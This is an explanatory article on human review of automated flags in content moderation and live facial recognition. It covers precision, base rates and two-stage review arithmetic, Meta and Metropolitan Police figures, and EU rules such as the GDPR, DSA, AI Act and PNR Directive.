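# Human review of automated flags in surveillance and content moderation

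## What human review of automated flags is and what it can correct

In human review of automated flags, a person called a reviewer examines something that an automated detector has marked, or flagged, as a possible violation or match, and decides whether the flag is right. Social media platforms use human review for posts and accounts, and police forces use it for faces that a camera picks out of a crowd. Border agencies and AI companies have their own versions.

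Detectors do the scanning because there are too few people to do it. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, while Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at over 15,000. If "billions" means only two billion, each reviewer would have to judge roughly 130,000 posts a day. In its early years, Facebook relied on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed one by one, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Detectors have since taken over much of the work of finding posts that may break the rules and deciding what to do about them. So when an organisation promises that a person checks the flags, it matters a great deal at what stage that check happens.

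### From scan to appeal

An Instagram user posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It showed symptoms of the disease in eight photographs, five of them with uncovered nipples. Instagram scanned the picture for nudity using a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. A classifier typically gives each item a score for how strongly it resembles the target category. The platform sets a threshold and flags any item that scores above it.

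Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that acts on it by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a reviewer. Instagram's software removed the breast cancer picture, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical and educational purposes and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. The case went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that examines Meta's moderation decisions, and on its advice Meta improved how the software handles such context. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send reviewers 2,500 additional items that the software would previously have removed.

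The sequence ends with an appeal, in which the user contests the decision and a person or an automated system reviews it again. If this review reaches the opposite conclusion, the platform withdraws the decision, which is called a reversal.

Police use of live facial recognition follows much the same steps. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, sets them out. Software finds the faces in a live camera feed, turns each into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist and produces a similarity score. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, which is the flag, and trained staff then decide whether to act on it, which may mean a conversation or an arrest. There is no built-in appeal, but a person stopped by mistake can explain on the spot and can go to a complaints body or a court afterwards.

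*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, explains that raising the threshold means fewer innocent people are wrongly matched but more wanted people are missed, and that lowering it has the opposite effect.

### The basic measures

Suppose a platform scans 10,000 posts, 100 of which really break its rules. The numbers here are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Scanned | Flagged | Not flagged | Reviewer confirms | Reviewer clears |
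|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 80 | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 120 | 9,780 | 12 | 108 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 84 | 116 |

Five measures come out of this table, and each has a different denominator:

- The base rate is the share of all scanned posts that really violate the rules: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The detector's recall is the share of real violations that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. A reviewer has a recall too, the share of correctly flagged violations that he or she confirms, here 72 of 80, or 90%.
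- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 200, or 40%. Among the flags that the reviewer confirms it rises to 72 of 84, or about 86%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector wrongly flags: 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.
- The clearing rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer recognises as wrong and clears: 108 of 120, or 90%.

A detector can have a false positive rate of about 1% even when most of its flags are wrong. Published figures often include the false positive rate but omit precision, the share of flags that are correct. The London Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, based on ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This is in effect a false positive rate. Calculating precision requires the total number of alerts, which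 the announcement doesn't give.

Test results need the same care. The National Physical Laboratory independently tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to the government guide, the algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising a person on the watchlist (recall) and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly matching a person who was not on it (false positive rate), with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that worst-case rate, three million faces would produce 500 false alerts, but the force counted ten. A worst-case rate from a test is an upper limit and does not reliably predict how many false alerts any one deployment will produce.

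Some error rates are reported without a clear denominator. Citing leaked Meta documents, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong or that 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts were deleted. The first reading is far more plausible, since on the second most ordinary Arabic posts would have been deleted. On the first reading, the algorithms' precision was 23%.

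### Four jobs for a person

"Human review" covers at least four kinds of work, and they correct different mistakes.

One is confirming a flag before anything happens to the person. Live facial recognition is the standard case. British Transport Police's *LFR policy* (2026) commits the force to having a human being make the decision to engage with anyone the software matches, and the government guide contains the promise that police "never rely solely on a machine". The Metropolitan Police figures allow a rough look at what this achieves. Of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025, officers did not stop four. They spoke to the other six, in each case for under five minutes, and arrested nobody. The force does not explain why the four went unstopped. Perhaps an officer compared the two images and saw that they differed, or perhaps nobody reached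 the person in time. So the check that took place before officers approached anyone cleared four of the ten at most, and the conversation sorted out the rest. Whether one calls that a clearing rate of 100% or of 40% depends on whether the harm in question is an arrest or a police stop. (Ten cases are very few, and a later statement, Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, adds little to the sample with 12 false alerts in a year.)

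Another job for reviewers is to decide only the uncertain cases. The software acts alone when its score is clear and sends the rest to people. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, because whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between the two people. Such posts go to reviewers who know the language and the subject, and who can escalate them to specialists. This puts human effort where it adds most, provided that the software's scores are a good guide to whether it is right. If the detector wrongly gives an item a very high score, the item never reaches the people who could have spotted the error.

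People also hear appeals after a platform has acted. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, published in March 2026 as the company began moving more enforcement to AI, Meta says people will make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. For an ordinary deleted post, it promises an appeal but doesn't specify that a person will decide it. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals, and the Oversight Board wants users to be able to add context when they appeal, for instance that a post quoting hate speech was condemning it. Appeals come after the harm has happened, and they reveal a mistake only if the affected person notices it and objects.

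The remaining job for human reviewers is to audit samples of what the machine has done. The clearest account is in *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. It covers hash matching, which compares a numerical fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known intimate images shared without consent. The guidance separates review for moderation, which decides what happens to an item, from review for quality assurance, in which moderators reassess a sample of past detections and decisions. Quality assurance is meant to find systematic faults rather than settle individual cases as they arise. It may lead to a better detector, but it won't correct a decision about a user's innocent picture if that picture falls outside the sample.

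The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which this guidance accompanies, say that a service may take down certain matches at once if it has enough confidence in its matching. Otherwise, it should treat a match as a reason to suspect the image and review it. The draft also asks for human moderators to review "an appropriate proportion" of detected content, so a company could comply and still remove many images that no person has looked at.

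### What review of flags cannot recover

All four jobs, as described so far, begin with something the detector has flagged. A reviewer who sees only flagged items can remove false positives but cannot catch violations the detector missed.

In the table above, 20 of the 100 violating posts stay up whatever the reviewer does. A perfect reviewer would confirm all 80 that the detector caught, and the system as a whole would then have a recall of 80%. The actual reviewer in the example wrongly clears eight of them, which brings it down to 72%. With the threshold held fixed, review can therefore leave recall where it was or lower it, and that is all. The police figures have the same shape. If the software recognises 89% of the watchlisted people who pass the camera, then 11 in every 100 walk by without an alert, and the best-trained officer in the country has no image to compare. Searches of recorded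 footage look different at first, since the software there returns a list of similar faces and a trained operator picks from it, but the operator still cannot pick a face that is not on the list. (According to the government guide, the laboratory found the right face on the list in 99% of searches where the database held it.)

Human review of flags protects people from wrongful removal or a wrongful stop. It protects the public from harmful content or dangerous people only indirectly, by making a lower flagging threshold tolerable. An organisation with enough reviewers to handle the extra false positives can lower its threshold and catch some violations it would otherwise have missed, though this gives the reviewers more work. Under Ofcom's guidance, a service that sets its matching to prioritise recall should expect to need a greater proportion of human review.

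Meta states that, for most kinds of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. This widely used statistic obscures the limit because it is easily mistaken for recall, the share of all violations that are found. Its denominator includes only content that Meta acted on, so the figure would be the same however many violations nobody found.

Finding items the detector missed requires a channel that does not depend on it. The oldest such channel is user reports. They have become more important at Meta since January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would wait for a report before acting on lower-severity violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Regulators also rely on reports. Ofcom (2026) has proposed that services make intimate image abuse easy to report and remove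 reported images within 48 hours. But Meta acknowledges that software resolves some reports without human review. Reports also depend on somebody seeing the item, recognising it and objecting to it, which is unlikely when material circulates among people who want it. Such reports are barely possible for facial recognition, because passers-by do not know who is on the watchlist.

Random samples of unflagged items do not depend on complaints, but finding violations this way takes a lot of work when they are rare. In the invented example, 20 of the 9,800 unflagged posts are violations, so a reviewer would read 490 posts, on average, to find one. Random sampling is therefore a decent way to estimate how much the detector misses, but it is impractical for removing violations from a platform. Ofcom's guidance mentions stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of content,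 so a service can sample more from groups where it expects violations.

Other investigations catch some of what automated flagging misses. Police keep looking for wanted people by ordinary means, even if a camera has missed them. On platforms, journalists or oversight bodies may investigate, with uneven results. The Oversight Board describes two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta added the American image to its bank of known violating images based on press reports. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta left that post up until the Board took the case. Most victims of such images are private individuals, whose cases neither the press nor the Board is likely to investigate.

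### Why organisations promise it

Many organisations promise human review even though it can correct only one kind of error, partly because that error matters most to the people flagged. Ofcom calls human oversight "an essential and well-recognised safeguard" for outcomes that are accurate, fair and suited to the context, and machines are weakest on context. Fairness is a separate reason for review, since someone facing a lost account or a police stop has a claim to be judged on their own case, which a good average error rate does not satisfy. Fairness matters more if some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

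Law is another reason for human review. Ofcom's hash-matching measures, which call for human moderators, came into force on 30 September 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), and other regimes have their own requirements. Public trust is also a reason, and police bodies discuss it openly. The College of Policing tells forces to build public confidence in how they use the technology, and recommends publishing their policies partly for that purpose. A promise that a trained officer always looks first is reassuring and easy to understand, but an officer can formally keep it by glancing at every alert and approving it, without studying the two faces.

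## Calculating what reviewers will face: base rates and two-stage arithmetic

An officer who approves every alert after a glance does little harm if nearly all the alerts are right, but a lot if most are wrong. An organisation can estimate which situation it will face before it hires any reviewers. It needs the base rate, the detector's recall and false positive rate, and a guess at how accurate the reviewers will be.

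### Bayes' rule for flags

A test of a detector measures how often it flags an item that really is a violation. A reviewer needs to know the reverse, which is how likely a flagged item is to be a violation. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gets from one to the other. Write b for the base rate, r for the detector's recall and f for its false positive rate. Of everything scanned, a share b × r consists of violations that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f consists of harmless items that it flags. This gives:

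precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 900 of the violating posts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%. About eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless posts.

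The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare a thing is when judging what a positive result means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If you test positive, your chance of being ill is about 1%. Most people don't expect this, and Axelsson admits that such results surprised him as well.

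Axelsson's paper on software that searches computer logs for break-ins is an early statement of the problem for automated detectors. He imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall fell to 70% at the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. The false positive rate therefore limits such a system far more than recall does. When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though some that looked for known attack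 patterns came close. He didn't expect progress to help, because faster computers write more log records without a matching increase in intruders.

Axelsson assumed that the alarms at his site would go to a single security officer, who probably had other duties. He also assumed that this officer could cope if about half the alarms were false, but admitted that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested to him that most operators would have stopped trusting the device at that rate. A later paper on the same problem, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, analyses rules for how long to wait before responding, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

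### Adding the reviewer

Now put a reviewer behind the platform's detector. The reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Violating posts | Harmless posts | Precision | Share of all violations still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 1,000 | 999,000 | – | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 81% |

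Precision rises from 8.3% to 62%, but nearly four in ten of the posts the platform removes are still harmless, even though a fairly careful person has looked at each one. The reviewer spares about 9,490 users a wrongful removal and puts 90 violating posts back up, so overall recall falls to 81%. At an assumed one minute per flag, the work takes about 181 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the scan, the odds that a post is a violation are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by r ÷ f, here 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The reviewer's confirmation multiplies them again by the reviewer's recall divided by the share of wrong flags the reviewer upholds, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The resulting odds are 1.62 to 1, a probability of 62%.

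This form of the calculation shows how much a careful reviewer improves precision. A clearing rate of 99% gives a multiplier of 90 and a final precision of 89%, while a clearing rate of 80% gives a multiplier of 4.5 and a final precision of 29%. A reviewer who approves every flag has a multiplier of 1 and leaves precision at 8.3%, but the platform can still say that a person checked every flag.

### When violations are rarer

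In the next table, only the base rate changes. The detector and the reviewer are the same as before, and each row is for a million scanned posts.

| Base rate | Violating posts | Flags to review | Precision of flags | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 91% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 18,900 | 48% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 14% |
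| 0.001% | 10 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 1.6% |

Overall recall is 81% in every row. The review workload hardly changes in the last three rows because almost all of it comes from the roughly one million harmless posts. In the bottom row, a reviewer reads about 1,100 flags for each real violation among them. Reviewers wrongly uphold flags on about 500 harmless posts whether there are 1,000 violations or ten.

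So a figure for precision after review reveals very little about the reviewers unless the base rate comes with it. The same person, working equally well, produces 94% on one kind of violation and 14% on another. (The lower rows are also too kind, since people tend to miss more of what they rarely see.)

A platform that cannot raise its low base rate will usually gain most by reducing the detector's false positives. In the 0.1% row, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the precision of the flags to 47% and the precision after review to 94%, and removes more than four-fifths of the reviewing. Raising the detector's recall to 100% instead would only increase the precision of the flags from 8.3% to 9.1%. However, if the platform lowers the false positive rate by raising the detector's threshold, it loses some recall.

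### When the same thing misleads both

All these calculations take the reviewer's 90% and 95% rates as given. That is safe if someone measured the rates on items this detector had flagged. If they come from a training exercise or a test on ordinary posts, multiplying the two stages assumes independent errors, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless post the detector flagged than any other harmless post.

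That assumption is often false, because the detector picked out these harmless posts for looking like violations, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose that one wrong flag in ten is a real lookalike, and that the reviewer clears only 20% of the lookalikes but still clears 95% of the other wrong flags. The reviewer then wrongly upholds about 1,250 flags on harmless posts instead of 500, and the final precision drops from 62% to 39%. A general test could still correctly measure the reviewer's clearing rate as 95%, since it would contain few lookalikes.

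The dependence sometimes helps, because a detector tends to catch the blatant violations that a reviewer is also likely to recognise, so the true overall recall may be higher than 81%. Detectors also make some mistakes that hardly any person would make. Instagram's software flagged the breast cancer picture as ordinary nudity although its purpose was written across the top in Portuguese, and a reviewer who read the language would have cleared the flag at once.

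Faces are a harder case, because an officer who checks an alert by comparing the two images has the same evidence as the software. The summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes how, near London Bridge in February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. People can also mistake one brother for another. If officers checked the alert before the stop, the check did not clear it.

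A check with different evidence ought to do better. Thompson had identity documents with him, and a document doesn't go wrong for the same reasons as a face comparison. But according to South West Londoner, a local news site, he showed officers several of them and they still held him for 30 minutes. Independent evidence only helps if the reviewer gives it more weight than the alert. (Thompson lost his case in April 2026. The High Court of Justice was deciding whether the force's policy of September 2024 left officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras, and it made no finding about how well they check alerts.)

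### The Metropolitan Police figures

From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts over 203 deployments; the force's own announcement left out the number of alerts. Ten of the alerts were false. That is 0.0003% of the faces, which is the rate the force announced, but 0.48% of the alerts, a rate about 1,500 times as high. An officer looking at an alert needs the higher rate, because the lower one measures how likely the cameras are to pick out a passer-by wrongly.

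Either way the precision is 99.5%, even though wanted people were rare. If the software recognises 89% of the people on the watchlist who pass, as the National Physical Laboratory's test found, then 2,067 correct alerts imply that about 2,320 of the faces belonged to people on the list, or one in 1,360. That is a slightly lower base rate than in the worked example, where precision was 8.3%. Precision was higher here because the false positive rate was some 3,000 times lower than the 1% assumed there. At the laboratory's worst-case false positive rate, precision would have been only 80%.

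Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported that 81% of the people flagged in the Met's early facial recognition trials were innocent, according to an independent study by Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray. South West Londoner reports from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false later fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

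The Metropolitan Police has since published figures for each 2026 deployment up to 16 October. The rows of *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to 295 deployments and 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false. By contrast, British Transport Police's pilot at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced a single alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against facial recognition.

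| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | As a share of faces | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3.15 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Metropolitan Police, Jan to mid-Oct 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.59% |
| British Transport Police pilot | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows have the same error rate per face, but nearly every alert was right in one and the only alert was wrong in the other. One alert is far too few to estimate precision, but the contrast shows that an error rate per face is little help to an officer judging an alert when nobody knows how many wanted people are walking by. The rise from 0.48% to 0.59% in the Metropolitan Police's rows could easily be due to chance.

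These figures mean that officers see about ten alerts per deployment and a false one roughly every 17 to 20 deployments. Officers on a camera van therefore get almost no practice at recognising false alerts, whereas a content moderator whose queue has 8.3% precision has to avoid being overwhelmed by them.

### What the force counts as false

In the 2026 record, an alert is false if the software identified the wrong person. Separate columns record whether the police had any reason to act. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March, all 15 alerts were true, but 12 led to no action. This explains how Big Brother Watch (2025) could say of the previous year's report that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, while the force claimed near-perfect accuracy, and both could be right. The Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests from deployments that year, or 46 for every 100 alerts. Watchlists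 also include people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check compliance. Anyone quoting a precision for facial recognition should say whether "correct" means the right person or a person the police needed to stop.

The record's "false alert rate" column again divides false alerts by the number of faces, not the number of alerts. In Croydon on 9 January, one alert in nine was false, or 11%, but the column gives 0.01%. In Uxbridge on 1 October, there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, or 0.008%, but the column gives 0.00008%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100.

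A count of false alerts also depends on somebody finding out who the person was. The Metropolitan Police lists 49 of the 2026 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established the person's identity. If all 49 were wrong, which is very unlikely, the false share of alerts would be 2.3%, which is still low but about four times the published 0.59%. A few rows of the record are also incomplete. The row for Bromley on 29 September lists seven alerts but classes none of them as true or false.

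### The ten people

Of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25, officers left four alone and spoke briefly to six. Ten cases are too few to give a usable clearing rate for the two-stage calculation. The observed rate is 40%, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fits the count reasonably well) runs from about 12% to 74%. The fact that none of the ten was arrested is only a little more informative, because a force that arrested one in five of the people it wrongly flagged would still have about an 11% chance of making no arrests in ten cases.

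The Metropolitan Police says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. It describes one false alert from its pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, where officers stopped the person and quickly realised the mistake. This supports the view that talking to people corrects errors, though the person still has to be stopped. Thompson's case, from before the reporting year began, shows that a stop can be long and unpleasant even without an arrest.

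Eight of the ten were black, and the force's claim that this imbalance is not statistically significant is only partly convincing. Significance depends on the share of black people one would expect among the ten. If half of those scanned were black, eight or more would come up by chance about one time in 18, just short of the usual standard for significance. If a quarter were black, it would happen about one time in 2,400. So on a simple test, the force's claim holds only if the expected share was around half.

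The expected share could be high for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In a complaint published by the Greater London Authority, a London Assembly member said that over half of the deployments in 2024 took place in areas with a higher proportion of black residents. The watchlist also matters, because a passer-by can only be mistaken for someone on it, so a list with many black faces gives black passers-by more chances of a false match.

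The algorithm may also contribute. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system falsely matched black people significantly more often at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. The Metropolitan Police uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, and says the laboratory found the system balanced at those settings. Fussey, who co-wrote the study of the early trials, told Biometric Update that the laboratory's report doesn't support the force's claims that there is no bias. This is hard to settle from the high thresholds alone, because they produce hardly any false matches to compare between groups.

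Ten cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. They are also too few to estimate the size of the imbalance precisely, because the 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. The imbalance is large enough to justify looking further, but the 2026 record doesn't give the ethnicity of the 17 people wrongly flagged since. At this year's pace, the force will need nearly five years to collect a hundred false alerts.

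## When the law requires a person to look

The promise that an officer will look at every facial recognition alert in London comes from police policy and national guidance. Several European Union laws require this kind of check, including the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive on screening air passengers, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms, the AI Act, and a temporary regulation on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse.

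| Rule | Who must look | At what | Before which action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive | Staff of a national passenger information unit | Every automated match | Passing the match to the police or another authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with real influence on the outcome | A decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Making the decision; under some exceptions, only if the person asks |
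| DSA, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff, as supervisors | A complaint about a moderation decision | Deciding the complaint, after the platform has already acted |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two trained people, separately | A remote biometric identification | Any action or decision based on it |
| Message-scanning regulation | A person, not further specified | New abuse material or suspected grooming | Reporting it to the police or a child protection organisation |

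None of these laws sets a minimum for how accurate the person has to be.

### Air passengers

Airlines that fly between the EU and other countries must send their passengers' booking records to a passenger information unit in the member state concerned. The records include names, itineraries, payment details and baggage information. The unit's software checks them against databases of wanted people and objects, and against criteria for travel behaviour that may point to terrorism or serious crime. Either check can flag a passenger.

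A Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged this system in a case (C-817/19) that reached the CJEU, the EU's highest court. According to European Commission figures that the Court cited, individual review found that at least five out of six people whom the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The Court still upheld the directive in June 2022. It accepted that the software had helped to identify some dangerous passengers, but held that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review that follows.

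The five-in-six figure counts the flags that reviewers cleared, so it partly measures the reviewers. It shows that, on the whole, they weren't approving whatever the software sent them, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining flags were right. If reviewers clear 500 of 600 flags, the 100 people they pass on may be all the real suspects and no one else. The figure would be the same if there were only 60 real suspects and the reviewers cleared six of them by mistake while passing on 46 innocent travellers.

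The judgment requires staff of the unit to examine each match individually and by non-automated means, whether it came from a database or from the criteria. They may pass a match on only if they find something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and they must hold it back if they have reason to believe the software's results are discriminatory. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria for the review and keep records that allow others to check whether the review was lawful. The authorities that receive a match may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger based only on the automated result. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes precedence.

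The Metropolitan Police's false alert figures depend only on whether the software identified the right person. Reasonable suspicion is a more demanding test, because a passenger information unit must also ask whether there are grounds to investigate that person.

Human review can protect passengers from being wrongly accused, but it also adds to how closely the state watches them. The Court noted that a match leads to a careful analysis of that person's records. The five in six who avoid a police inquiry do so only after an official has gone through the details of their journey.

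The duty to review also limits which software a unit may use. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, which the Court read as excluding self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The Court reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer cannot check it and a passenger cannot challenge it. The wording may not exclude a model that engineers train once and then freeze, though the same concern about opacity could apply.

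The authorities must ensure that passengers can understand how the criteria work so that they can bring a challenge, but need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this seems to require telling people about a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required at the time.

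### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies much more widely, including to loans and job applications. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing an account that someone depends on for income could qualify, but having a single post deleted usually would not.

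There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, nobody has to review the decision unless the person asks, but the organisation must let them request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the article by having an employee click a button. EU data protection authorities anticipated this in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), where they interpret the article to mean that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber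 argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

When people rely heavily on a machine's output, the law can also treat that output as the decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerns a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to meet their payments. The agency argued in effect that only the lenders made decisions. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an organisation whose reviewers nearly always follow the detector may have trouble arguing that people make its decisions.

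A 2016 directive, rather than the GDPR, applies to the police when they investigate crime. Like the GDPR, it restricts solely automated decisions. The passenger information units fall under that directive, while the airlines that send them the data fall under the GDPR.

### Complaints about moderation

The DSA lets a platform remove a post without a person seeing it, but people must be involved if the user complains. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Small companies are mostly exempt.

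This gives European users more than Meta's general promise of an appeal against an ordinary deletion, but "supervision" is a loose term. It would clearly cover an employee who reads each complaint, and it might also cover one who oversees software that drafts the answers. The article doesn't specify how closely the employee has to look.

The right to complain also belongs to people who reported a post that the platform then left up. A complaint can therefore lead to the removal of a post that the detector missed. (The DSA separately requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation.)

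### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used by police and at borders but not those used for ordinary content moderation. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

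The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing passing faces with a watchlist. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 violating posts in a million, one reviewer raised precision to 62%. If two such reviewers must agree and their errors are independent, precision rises to 97%, but the system catches 73% of violations instead of 81%. If one wrong flag in ten is a lookalike that usually fools reviewers, precision is 39% with one reviewer and only 52% with two. Two officers who compare the same photographs of two brothers may well both mistake them for the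 same person, even if the officers work in separate rooms.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Public authorities have most reason to use such systems in these fields, so a government could exempt most of its own use by passing a law.

Article 14 is not yet in effect. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A narrower rule has applied since February 2025. Where the Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects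 on a person based solely on the system's output.

### Private messages

EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 this protection has covered webmail and messaging apps. A company that wants to scan its users' messages for child sexual abuse therefore needs an exception. A temporary regulation provided one in 2021, which allowed scanning but did not require it.

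That regulation lapsed on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament had rejected an extension on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, tried again in July. Members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 against its text, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive to combat online*. Rejection at that stage requires an absolute majority of all members, however, and the Parliament amended the text instead.

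MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026) reported that member states gave the renewed law, Regulation 2026/1881, final approval on 23 July. The regulation is dated 24 July, and Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverdirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, gives 28 July as the publication date. It entered into force three days later, after nearly four months without a legal basis, and runs until 3 April 2028.

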